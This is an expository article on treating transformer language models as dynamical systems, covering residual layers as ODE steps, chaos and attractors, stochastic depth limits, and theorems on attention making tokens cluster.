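# Transformers as dynamical systems, and what this predicts about drift, attractors and instability

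## Two kinds of time in a transformer: layers and generated tokens

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for tasks such as translation. A dynamical system is anything with a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one, such as a planet in its orbit or an animal population counted once a year. Mathematicians know a good deal about when such systems settle down, when they repeat themselves, and when tiny differences grow until forecasting becomes hopeless. The question is whether that knowledge can predict how a language model will behave in a long interaction, for example whether a chatbot will drift away from its instructions after a hundred turns, or whether two models in conversation with each other will end up repeating themselves.

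A transformer generates text through two processes that happen over time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through its layers, one after another. The text then grows by one token each time the network runs. Both processes are dynamical systems, but they have different states and rules.

### From text to the next token

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores a learned list of numbers called an embedding. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small open model that *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies most closely, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and embeddings of 896 numbers each. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network carries at each position in the text. Each layer reads this vector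 and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. Mathematicians who write about transformers also call this vector a "token".

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. From the vector xᵢ at position i it computes a query, Qxᵢ, and from the vector at every position j a key, Kxⱼ, and a value, Vxⱼ, where Q, K and V are matrices of learned numbers. The inner product ⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩ measures how well the key at j matches the query at i. A function known as softmax then turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one:

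Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩) / Σₘ exp(β⟨Qxᵢ, Kxₘ⟩)

Finally, the block adds the weighted average Σⱼ AᵢⱼVxⱼ to the stream at position i. The notation follows Rigollet (2026), *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*. The number β is the attention sharpness. If there are only two tokens, with matches of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at β = 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at β = 5. Vaswani and colleagues use 1/√dₖ in place of β, where dₖ is the number of components in each query and key vector. They do this because vectors with many components tend to have large inner products, which would otherwise push nearly all the weight onto one token.

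A real layer does this many times in parallel, with a different Q, K and V for each "head", and adds up the results. In a language model, a causal mask also limits the sums to positions at or before i, so no token's vector depends on later text. Adding a token at the end therefore leaves the vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. No information passes between tokens here. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard length, in most current designs just before it enters a block, and so keeps the numbers from growing out of hand over dozens of layers. Put together, a layer turns x into x′ in two moves:

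z = x + Attention(Norm(x)), then x′ = z + FeedForward(Norm(z))

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It divides the scores by the sampling temperature T, and a second softmax turns them into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. When T is close to zero, it takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

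One pass through the network yields a single token. To produce a whole reply, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the entire network again. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) give the example of a user who wants a flight to Boston and gets the answer "I can do that. Morning or afternoon?" This reply takes eleven passes through the network, each on a text one token longer than the last.

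### States, attractors and chaos in a one-line formula

The vocabulary of dynamical systems is easiest to learn on a system whose state is a single number. The logistic map is a crude model of an animal population:

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ·(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r sets how fast the animals breed. The state is x, the formula is the update rule, and a trajectory is the list of values you get by applying the rule repeatedly from some starting point.

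With r = 2.8 and a starting value of 0.2, the next values are 0.448, 0.692, 0.596 and 0.674, and they keep oscillating around 0.643 by smaller and smaller amounts. That number is a fixed point because the rule maps it to itself. It is also an attractor because each step multiplies a small deviation by about −0.8, so nearby trajectories approach it and stay. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting values that lead to it, is everything strictly between 0 and 1. Bigger systems can have several attractors, each with its own basin, so the outcome depends on where the system starts.

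At r = 3.2, the same start gives 0.512, 0.800, 0.513, 0.799, and the population then keeps alternating between the last two values. The attractor is now a two-step cycle. The map still has a fixed point at 0.6875, but each step multiplies a small deviation from it by −1.2, so nearby trajectories move away. This qualitative change in long-run behavior between r = 2.8 and r = 3.2 is called a bifurcation. In this map it happens at r = 3, where the multiplier passes −1.

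At r = 3.9 the values run 0.624, 0.915, 0.303, 0.824, 0.566, 0.958, 0.156, and never settle or repeat, but they stay between 0 and 1. The rule is deterministic, yet if the start is 0.200001 instead of 0.2, the two trajectories agree closely for a while, then separate, and after roughly thirty steps are unrelated. This behavior is called chaos. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast the trajectories separate: over n steps, a small gap grows on average in proportion to exp(λn). At r = 3.9 the exponent is about 0.5, so gaps grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. At r = 2.8 it is about −0.22, so gaps shrink by about a fifth per step. Chaos requires both a positive exponent and trajectories that stay within bounds. The rule "double the number" has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, because its trajectories run off to infinity.

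At r = 3.8282, just below the threshold where a stable three-step cycle appears, the trajectory falls into what looks like a three-step cycle, follows it for dozens of steps, and then leaves it. Anyone who stopped watching early would mistake this for an attractor. Mathematicians call a state metastable if it lasts much longer than it took to form, but not forever. Distinguishing metastable states from attractors is a practical problem with language models because every experiment ends at some point.

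In all these cases r stayed the same from one step to the next, which makes the map an autonomous system. If r changed at every step, the term "fixed point" would lose most of its use, because 0.643, which is fixed at r = 2.8, moves at r = 3.2.

### Depth time and generation time

Depth time counts layers. The state is the whole array X of token vectors, and one layer takes it from Xₖ to Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + Fₖ(Xₖ), which resembles one small time step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. F has a subscript because each layer has its own learned weights, so the update rule changes at every step. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) points out that mathematicians usually prove theorems about token clustering for the autonomous case, in which the weights are the same at every layer. Some real language models do work this way, including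 ALBERT, which Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) compare with their equations in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, but they are exceptions. Depth time also has few steps. The six open models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) have between 40 and 88 layers, so a theorem about the limit of infinitely many layers may or may not describe the 40th.

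Generation time counts generated tokens or, on a coarser scale, rewrites or turns of a conversation. The state is approximately the text so far. At each step, the model runs a full pass through all its layers, randomly samples a token, and appends it to the text. Generation is closer than depth to the logistic map in that every step uses the same weights, but further from it in that the state keeps growing, up to the model's context limit. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and *You don't need long context* (2026) ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, with windows of up to a million tokens.

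| | Depth time | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| State | The vectors of all tokens at one layer | The text so far |
| Rule | One layer: attention, then feed-forward | One full pass, then choose a token and append it |
| Same rule at each step? | No, except in models that reuse one layer's weights | Yes, but the state gets longer |
| Noise | None apart from rounding | Random choice of token, except in greedy decoding |
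| Number of steps | Fixed, usually dozens | Open-ended, up to the context limit |

Papers divide and name these kinds of time differently. Amo Alonso and Pavone use four axes, two more than the table. One of the added axes is exchanges with a user or with software, which they separate because part of the update then comes from outside the model and follows an unknown rule. The other is position within the text. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls a trajectory "vertical" if it follows one token up through the layers and "horizontal" if it follows the newest token from one generation step to the next.

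The same paper illustrates why layers and generated tokens need separate treatment. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the embeddings fed into a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding to exclude randomness. Across the layers of a single pass, the disturbance grew quickly at first, leveled off, and then shrank toward the end. Across generated tokens, the disturbed and undisturbed runs typically produced identical text for some time, until the most likely token differed at one step and the texts diverged quickly. Shrinkage in the last layers therefore does not imply that the text will be stable. Likewise, a conversation that repeats itself is not evidence that token vectors merge inside the network.

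### What counts as a prediction

"Attractor" is a loose term. Anyone who sees a chatbot repeat itself can call the repetition an attractor afterwards, and can call it metastable if it stops, but neither label helps predict what a chatbot will do.

Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation, which is fitting a theory to facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another predicts all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads on the hundredth toss, but most people would trust only the second person's prediction.

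Some philosophers deny that it matters whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data that support it. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Colin Howson gave an example in which data support a hypothesis built from them. Someone who draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and finds that a third are black can reasonably conclude that about a third of the tickets in the urn are black. But the inference works because there is already good reason to trust the model of random draws, which leaves only one number to estimate. No one has such a well-tested model of a long conversation with a chatbot, and researchers have much freedom in choosing how to describe one, so a forecast made beforehand is a valuable safeguard.

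Novelty depends on more than timing. Alan Musgrave proposed that a result counts as novel for a theory if the best available rival does not also imply it. The slow turning of Mercury's orbit was a success for Einstein, even though astronomers had long known about it, because it did not follow in any straightforward way from Newton's mechanics. For language models, the rival explanation is often just random sampling. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps, sorted the final texts into clusters, and compared pairs of runs that had the same prompt and no disturbance. In the main setting, about 35 percent of the pairs ended in different clusters, a rate called the control divergence. A theory that predicted that 40 percent of disturbed runs would end in a different cluster would therefore predict little beyond what random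 sampling already produces.

A claim about drift or instability is a prediction if it states a quantity before the measurement and a simpler account would not have given the same value. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for the theory of training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They ask for falsifiable, quantitative claims and candor about where the theory breaks down. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for describing trained models in great detail but rarely predicting, before training, what a model will do.

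In Jones's experiment, the loop feeds back a soft token, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing a single token. The prompt stays fixed, so the rule is the same at every step and the state never grows. Close to a setting where a cycle has just vanished, trajectories linger, much as the logistic map does at r = 3.8282. Jones calculated the length of this delay from the network's own derivatives and fixed each forecast before running the trajectories that would test it. In 42 of 48 cases, the forecast was within one iterate of the return map, roughly one trip around the old cycle. The other six forecasts, all at the same one of the four thresholds, were between 3.1 and 5.2 percent too short. It is hard to think of a simpler explanation for these results. However, they concern an artificial loop, and Jones states that ordinary sampled generation,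 with its growing context, is a different system.

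## Layers as steps of a differential equation

A residual layer adds something to the token vectors it receives: Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + Fₖ(Xₖ). Numerical analysts know this form well. An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, gives the velocity of a system at every moment:

dX/dt = F(t, X)

Few such equations have a solution that anyone can write down, so a computer follows them in small steps. The simplest recipe, Euler's method, treats the velocity as constant for a short time h and moves the system in a straight line:

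X(t + h) ≈ X(t) + h·F(t, X(t))

A residual layer is an Euler step with step size h = 1 and velocity Fₖ at time k. Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025) write a whole transformer layer this way, including normalization, in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*.

Any stack of residual layers is Euler's method for some ordinary differential equation, so we learn little about transformers from the algebra alone. Theorems about such an equation concern its exact solution, so they apply to a network only if the network's states after each layer stay close to that solution.

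The equation dx/dt = −3x shows how this can fail. Starting from x = 1, the solution decays smoothly toward zero and reaches 0.050 at t = 1. Euler's method with step h multiplies x by 1 − 3h each time:

| Step h | Multiplier | First values | Value at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.25 |
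| 1 | −2 | 1, −2, 4, −8 | −2 |

At h = 0.5 the values still approach zero, but they change sign at every step, which no solution of the equation can do. At h = 1 they oscillate and grow without limit, while the equation's solutions decay.

The effect of the step size h depends on how strongly the velocity responds to a change in x. A step of 1 with velocity −0.3x gives the same values as a step of 0.1 with velocity −3x, because h multiplied by this sensitivity is 0.3 in both cases. The "step of 1" in a transformer is therefore a convention, and to learn whether the steps are coarse one has to measure how much each layer's update changes when its input changes. For attention, the update can change a lot. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* that the bound on this sensitivity grows exponentially with the size of the token vectors.

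### Attention and feed-forward blocks as alternating motions

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, worked out what kind of equation a transformer layer resembles. They treated the n tokens as particles with positions x₁, …, xₙ and wrote

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ, [x₁, …, xₙ], t) + G(xᵢ, t)

F is the interaction between particles and corresponds to attention. G acts on each particle separately and corresponds to the feed-forward block. Lu and colleagues use terms from fluid mechanics, calling F diffusion and G convection.

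A transformer layer does not evaluate F and G at the same point and add them. It applies attention first and gives the result to the feed-forward block:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + γF(xᵢ, [x₁, …, xₙ], t), then xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + γG(x̃ᵢ, t)

Here γ is the step size. Numerical analysts call this procedure Lie–Trotter splitting. When a velocity is the sum of two parts, the method follows the first part alone for a time γ and then the second part alone for the same time. Because the order matters, the result is slightly off even if the method follows each part exactly. In that case, the error after one step is (γ²/2)(F′G − G′F) plus smaller terms, where F′ and G′ are the derivatives of F and G.

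Strang–Marchuk splitting, a well-known remedy, takes half a step of G, a full step of F, and another half step of G. The symmetry cancels the γ² term and leaves an error of order γ³. Lu and colleagues turned this into an architecture, the Macaron Net, which has a feed-forward block on each side of attention, each contributing half its output. They made each feed-forward block half as wide as usual, which kept the number of parameters the same.

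The new layer did better than the standard design. On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 34.4 to 35.4. On English-to-German, it rose from 27.3 to 28.9 for the base model and from 28.4 to 30.2 for the large one. The last gain is partly due to training, because Lu and colleagues used bigger batches for the large model, following a setup that had already reached 29.3 without the new layer. They also retrained BERT, Google's text-understanding model, with both designs on the same data. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT averaged 77.4 with the standard design and 79.7 with the new layer.

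These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence for the differential equation. The theorem about γ³ assumes that each part of the motion is solved exactly, but the Macaron Net takes one Euler step for each part. An Euler step has an error of order γ², so the new layer is no higher in order than the old one. Also, γ² and γ³ are equal when γ = 1. A second feed-forward block may be useful for reasons unrelated to numerical accuracy.

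### What the continuous limit requires

A limit theorem is a statement about a whole family of networks, with 10 layers, 100 layers, 1,000 layers and so on. Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, describe a family for which the passage to an equation works. They fix a time span T and two functions, U(t, X) for attention and V(t, X) for the feed-forward block, defined at every depth t between 0 and T. A network with L layers has step h = T/L. Its layer k uses U and V at depth kh and multiplies the output of each block by h:

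X′ = X + hU(t, X) + hV(t, X + hU(t, X))

An Euler step for dX/dt = U + V differs from this layer only in that V acts on X instead of X + hU. These two inputs differ by order h. If V is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, then the two values of V also differ by order h. Both are multiplied by h in the update, so the layer and the Euler step differ by order h². The Euler step also differs from the exact solution by order h². Bethencourt de León and Holm give only this one-step estimate, for a layer with a single attention head and no normalization. Adding up the errors over L = T/h layers, as in the usual textbook argument, gives a total error of order h, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the error.

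Treating layers as steps of a differential equation relies on two conditions. Each layer's update must shrink in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and the weights must vary smoothly with depth, so that neighboring layers in a deep network are nearly identical. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) proves convergence to an ODE for general residual networks under the same conditions. Barboni and colleagues instead start with a transformer that has a continuum of layers, possibly infinitely many attention heads, and no feed-forward block. They prove that its equations have a unique solution and that training it is well defined.

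Whether trained networks satisfy the conditions is an empirical question. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) notes that training does not guarantee that weights vary smoothly from layer to layer, and tests whether they do in networks with up to 9,100 layers. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) shows that the answer can depend on the nonlinearity. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the suitably rescaled weights approached a continuous function of depth, whereas with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, even the running total of the weights approached a jagged curve.

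Whether a trained network's layers behave like steps of a differential equation also depends on its initial weights. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) proves for linear networks that if neighboring layers start with similar weights, the weights stay similar during training and converge to a smooth function of depth as layers are added. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) makes the connection to differential equations precise for trained nonlinear networks. In one of its examples of a suitable initialization, every layer starts with the same random matrix, but engineers usually draw each layer's weights independently.

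### Independent random weights lead to a stochastic equation

Suppose that each of 100 layers pushes a token by 0.01 in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel, and the token ends up about 0.1 from where it began. With 10,000 layers and pushes of 0.0001, it ends up only about 0.01 away. So if independent random updates shrink like 1/L, where L is the number of layers, the total displacement approaches zero as layers are added. If they shrink like 1/√L instead, the pushes are 0.1 with 100 layers and 0.01 with 10,000, and the total displacement is about 1 in both cases. The path then approaches Brownian motion, the jittery path of a pollen grain in water, rather than a smooth curve. The limit is a stochastic differential equation, which combines a velocity with a continually changing random force.

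Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, prove this for a simplified transformer that has attention and normalization to unit length but no feed-forward blocks. The value matrices are random and independent across layers, while the query and key matrices stay fixed. As the number of layers goes to infinity, token i follows

dYᵢ = −((d − 1)σ²/2)·‖Aᵢ‖²·Yᵢ dt + σ·P(dW·Aᵢ)

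Aᵢ is the attention-weighted average at token i, d is the number of components in the token's vector, σ² is the variance of the random weights, and dW is a matrix of small random increments. P removes the part of the random push that points along Yᵢ, so the token moves sideways on the sphere of unit vectors. These steps would slowly carry it off the sphere, but the first term cancels this outward drift.

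W has no index i because all tokens in a layer pass through the same value matrix. The tokens therefore share the same noise, unlike molecules, which heat jostles separately. This shared noise can drive two tokens to opposite points of the sphere, whereas the corresponding equation without noise brings them together.

This theorem covers a network before training. Training adds a component that is similar from one layer to the next, so Fedorov and colleagues also study a mixture of a regular update of order 1/L and noise of order 1/√L, which they regard as a first step toward trained models. One of their experiments bears on the choice between the two limits. They trained image classifiers with 128 attention layers from two starting points, one with the same value matrix in every layer, consistent with the ODE limit, and one with independent random value matrices. The classifiers that started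 with independent matrices ended up more accurate.

### Building the equation into a model

A model can also be built so that its weights are guaranteed to vary smoothly with depth. Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural ODE Transformers* for language models of up to about a billion parameters. A small network takes the depth t, encoded as a set of sine waves, and outputs every attention and feed-forward matrix for that depth, so the model does not store separate weights for each layer. An ODE solver then carries the tokens from t = 0 to t = T, and the number of layers is the number of steps the solver takes.

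Tong and colleagues compared models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, their smallest model scored 22.06, against 22.60 for an ordinary GPT-style transformer of the same shape. For the largest model, built on the Llama design, the scores were 9.68 and 10.17. Requiring the weights to change smoothly therefore did not raise perplexity. Requiring them to be identical in every layer raised it a great deal. On a smaller set of Wikipedia articles, a model with shared weights scored 36.27, against 22.84 for smoothly varying weights and 22.87 for ordinary ones. The autonomous equations that mathematicians find easiest to analyze correspond to shared weights, so they describe the model that performed worst.

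If the solver's steps were fine enough, changing their number would have little effect. Tong and colleagues trained models with 18 steps and converted them to 9, 12 or 24. The converted models worked well, in several cases better than an ordinary 24-layer transformer, but only after further training with the new number of steps. The results therefore show that the design is flexible, but not how closely the 18 steps followed the underlying equation.

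With a differential equation in hand, one can also calculate Lyapunov exponents. Doing so for the whole system is impractical, since 1,000 tokens with 768 numbers each make a state of 768,000 dimensions. Tong and colleagues instead estimate how a small change in input token i affects output token j. They solve

dYᵢⱼ/dt = Jᵢⱼ(t)·Yᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ begins as the identity matrix and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of token j's velocity with respect to token i. In a news story about the Korean band BIGBANG, when the next word was "its", the measure highlighted the band's name.

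These exponents help show which words matter, but a positive one is not a sign of chaos, because a proper Lyapunov exponent is an average over unlimited time and depth ends at T. The equation also includes only the direct influence of token i on token j. A full calculation would add the changes that pass from i to j through a third token.

### Trajectories through ordinary trained models

Standard transformers aren't built to make a token's vector change smoothly from layer to layer, but researchers can record the vector after each layer and trace its path. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and ran them through GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They followed the last token of each piece and found that the paths formed a tight bundle. When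 they kept only the 256 most important directions after each layer, the model's next-token probabilities stayed fairly close to the originals, with a discrepancy about a tenth of that between unrelated texts. The 256 directions turn gradually from layer to layer, so the bundle lies on a curved surface and eventually spans the full space.

They then fitted a simple formula for getting from layer t to layer t + τ:

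x(t + τ) = R(t + τ)·Λ(t, τ)·R(t)ᵀ·x(t) + w(t, τ)

R(t)ᵀ expresses the vector in the bundle's main directions at layer t, Λ stretches it along each direction by as much as the bundle has stretched, and R(t + τ) rotates the result to the main directions at the later layer. The remainder w looked like Gaussian noise, and its variance grew by about 20 percent per layer. By interpolating R and Λ between layers, Sarfati and colleagues obtained a Langevin equation, a type of stochastic differential equation that physicists use for particles in a fluid. The forward pass is deterministic, and w stands for everything the linear formula misses, so this noise has a different meaning from the noise in Fedorov's theorem.

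The simulated bundles look much like the real ones, and a linear classifier could barely tell extrapolated points from true ones, with accuracies between 46 and 61 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because R and Λ come from the measured bundle at both layers, which gives the extrapolated cloud the right spread in every direction by construction. The variance of the individual errors depended on the layer being predicted but not on how far ahead the prediction reached, so a forecast for layer 20 was about as wrong from layer 19 as from layer 10. In a real Langevin process the shorter forecast would be much better, so the equation describes how the bundle moves as a whole but does not track individual tokens.

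The pattern comes from training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the tokens moved along straight, nearly parallel lines and the formula for the noise failed. When Sarfati and colleagues randomized only layers 13 to 24, the tokens moved normally up to layer 12 and then stopped, apart from a little diffusion. The formula also fit Llama 2 7B. It fit Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models too, except at the final layer, which moved tokens in a way the formula did not predict.

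*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, before each attention block and each feed-forward block. Each component of the stream correlated strongly with its own value one block earlier, above 0.8 even in the first layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Much of this is because each block adds its output to the stream rather than replacing it. The updates also grew larger with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. Plots of single components against their rate of change showed abrupt turns from one block to the next, whereas a finely resolved solution of a differential equation would turn gradually. The plots also contained loops, about eleven per component, which the paper compares to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, so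 these may reflect only fluctuation.

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested stability by moving the residual stream to an arbitrary point in a two-dimensional plane partway through the network. The stream moved back toward its normal path after displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after displacements at layer 0 or 31. They describe the recovery as "attractor-like". The "like" is needed because the rule changes at every layer and the process stops after 32 layers, so the stream has no long run in which to approach an attractor. The test also used only one prompt.

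*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses movement from layer to layer as one of its signals for detecting mistakes in a model's reasoning, and shows that this movement alone does not determine what the model computed.

### How coarse the steps are

A more direct check of the two conditions for the continuous limit, small updates and smooth weights, uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. For a residual layer the Jacobian is I + R, where the identity I comes from the vector the layer passes along and R comes from its update. If a layer were a fine Euler step, R would be tiny. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. In Llama, the size of R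 relative to I + R fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones, and the other two models followed the same pattern. The steps therefore become finer with depth, but even the late ones are coarse compared with Euler steps for the equation dx/dt = −3x, which give a ratio of 0.43 with a step size of 0.1 and 0.03 with a step size of 0.01.

Their measurements also give less direct evidence about smoothness. For each layer, they found the 64 input directions that it amplifies most and the 64 output directions in which the amplified signal emerges. In the late layers of Llama, these two sets overlap by 0.55 or more, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random directions would give 0.016. If the next layer were nearly the same, its input directions should overlap with the previous layer's output directions to a similar degree, but the measured overlap between neighboring layers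 is close to 0.016. OLMo has this mismatch both before and after training. Each calculation used a context of a single token, so the results do not include the influence of tokens on one another.

Other evidence supports this. Tong and colleagues found no clear pattern from layer to layer in the eigenvalues of ordinary transformers' attention matrices, unlike in their own model. Lauga and colleagues used the ODE view to train a 12-layer transformer faster. They repeatedly trained two half-depth versions, one with the odd layers and one with the even layers, and transferred the results to the full network. The simplest rule from numerical analysis would copy each trained layer onto its neighbor, which is harmless if neighbors are nearly equal. They judged that this would lose too much information with only a dozen layers, so they moved each neighbor only a quarter of the way toward the trained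 layer. With this rule, they reached the same training loss with 44 percent less computation.

For an ordinary language model with tens of layers, the differential equation is best regarded as an analogy. Limit theorems for it exist, but they cover families of networks that current models do not appear to belong to, and nobody has shown that the approximation error is small at 32 or 80 layers. The equation is closer to a literal description of Tong's model, because that model's weights are a smooth function of depth.

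The difference matters when a theorem depends on continuity. Under an ODE without a causal mask, two tokens with different vectors can approach each other but never meet in finite time, because all tokens follow the same velocity field and its trajectories cannot cross. A network that updates tokens in discrete steps can merge them or move them past each other. A result proved for the equation may therefore not hold for the network, and needs to be tested on the actual layers.

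However, much of dynamical systems theory does not need the continuous limit. Fernando and Guitchounts, for example, treated each layer as a single discrete step and multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers. They found that a small disturbance at the first layer of Llama reaches the last layer along only about 7 of 4,096 possible directions. In OLMo, the number was about 326 before training and 42 after.

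## Tokens as particles that attract one another

The best-known theorems about the motion of token vectors concern a transformer with most of its parts removed. Geshkovski and colleagues keep attention and normalization but drop the feed-forward blocks, the causal mask and all attention heads except one. They also give every layer the same weights, with the query, key and value matrices all equal to the identity matrix. Each token then moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens, with more similar tokens weighted more heavily. They treat depth as continuous time, but state that the same techniques give their results for discrete layers too.

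### The self-attention flow

Each of the n tokens is a vector xᵢ of length 1 with d components, so it is a point on a sphere. It moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ), where Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / Zᵢ and Zᵢ = Σₘ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₘ⟩)

The inner product ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical tokens, 0 for perpendicular tokens and −1 for opposite ones. The Aᵢⱼ are ordinary attention weights with sharpness β, and Zᵢ is the sum that normalizes them. The projection Pᵢ(y) = y − ⟨xᵢ, y⟩xᵢ keeps only the part of the velocity tangent to the sphere, so the token stays on the sphere.

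The projection represents normalization. In real models, normalization also multiplies each component by a learned factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Geshkovski and colleagues checked these factors in ALBERT XLarge, a model that reuses one layer's weights. The factors had a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so a sphere is a fair approximation for that model.

If two tokens are at right angles, with x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and β = 1, the first token puts a weight of 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the second, so the average is (0.73, 0.27). The projection removes the 0.73, because a token already points in its own direction and its weight on itself never moves it. The first token therefore moves toward the second at speed 0.27, and the second moves toward the first at the same speed. At β = 5, the weight on the other token and the speed both fall to 0.007.

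A second version of the flow replaces Zᵢ with the number of tokens:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ((1/n) Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)xⱼ)

Mathematicians call this the unnormalized flow because the attention weights are no longer normalized. The tokens still stay on the sphere. The pull between two tokens is now equally strong in both directions, which makes the equation easier to analyze.

### An energy that can only rise

Both flows raise the same quantity, the interaction energy:

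E = (1/(2βn²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)

It is largest when all tokens coincide, because every inner product is then 1. (At β = 0, the average inner product takes its place.) Differentiating E along the first flow gives

dE/dt = (1/n²) Σᵢ Zᵢ‖dxᵢ/dt‖²

For the unnormalized flow, n replaces Zᵢ. Every term is a square times a positive number, so the energy rises as long as any token moves. This rules out cycles and chaos, because a trajectory that returned to an earlier state, or repeatedly came arbitrarily close to it, would have to lose the energy it had gained.

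The unnormalized flow is gradient ascent, meaning that it always moves in the direction in which the energy rises fastest. The first flow is also gradient ascent if the displacement of token i is measured on a scale that depends on Zᵢ. Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* that the choice of scale doesn't change where the equilibria are or whether they are peaks or saddles of the energy. One analysis of the equilibria therefore covers both flows.

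If the value matrix is minus the identity, the velocity changes sign and the tokens repel one another. The energy then falls, and the token distribution with the least energy is the one spread evenly over the sphere.

### Why nearly every start leads to full agreement

The central theorem is that, in both flows, all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. It holds for any number of tokens, any β ≥ 0 and any dimension d ≥ 3. Full agreement is therefore an attractor whose basin covers nearly the whole space. The theorem comes from research on groups of agents, such as robots, that must settle on a common direction. Markdahl, Thunberg and Goncalves proved it in *Almost global consensus on the n-sphere* (2016), before transformers existed, and Criscitiello and colleagues later gave a short proof.

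"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, so a randomly chosen start has probability zero of being one. In one exception, a token sits exactly at the north pole and the others form a symmetric ring around the south pole. The ring shrinks to a point, but its pulls on the northern token cancel, so that token stays where it is. *Almost global consensus on the n-sphere* mentions that, for topological reasons, no continuous rule for moving points on a sphere can avoid all such exceptions.

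The proof begins by showing that the tokens come to rest. The energy is analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. For functions of this kind, Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that near any equilibrium X*

|E(X) − E(X*)| ≤ C‖∇E(X)‖ᶜ, with c > 1

The slope therefore cannot be tiny while much energy remains to be gained, so a trajectory travels only a finite distance and converges to a single equilibrium. If the landscape were smooth but not analytic, the trajectory could wind around forever without settling.

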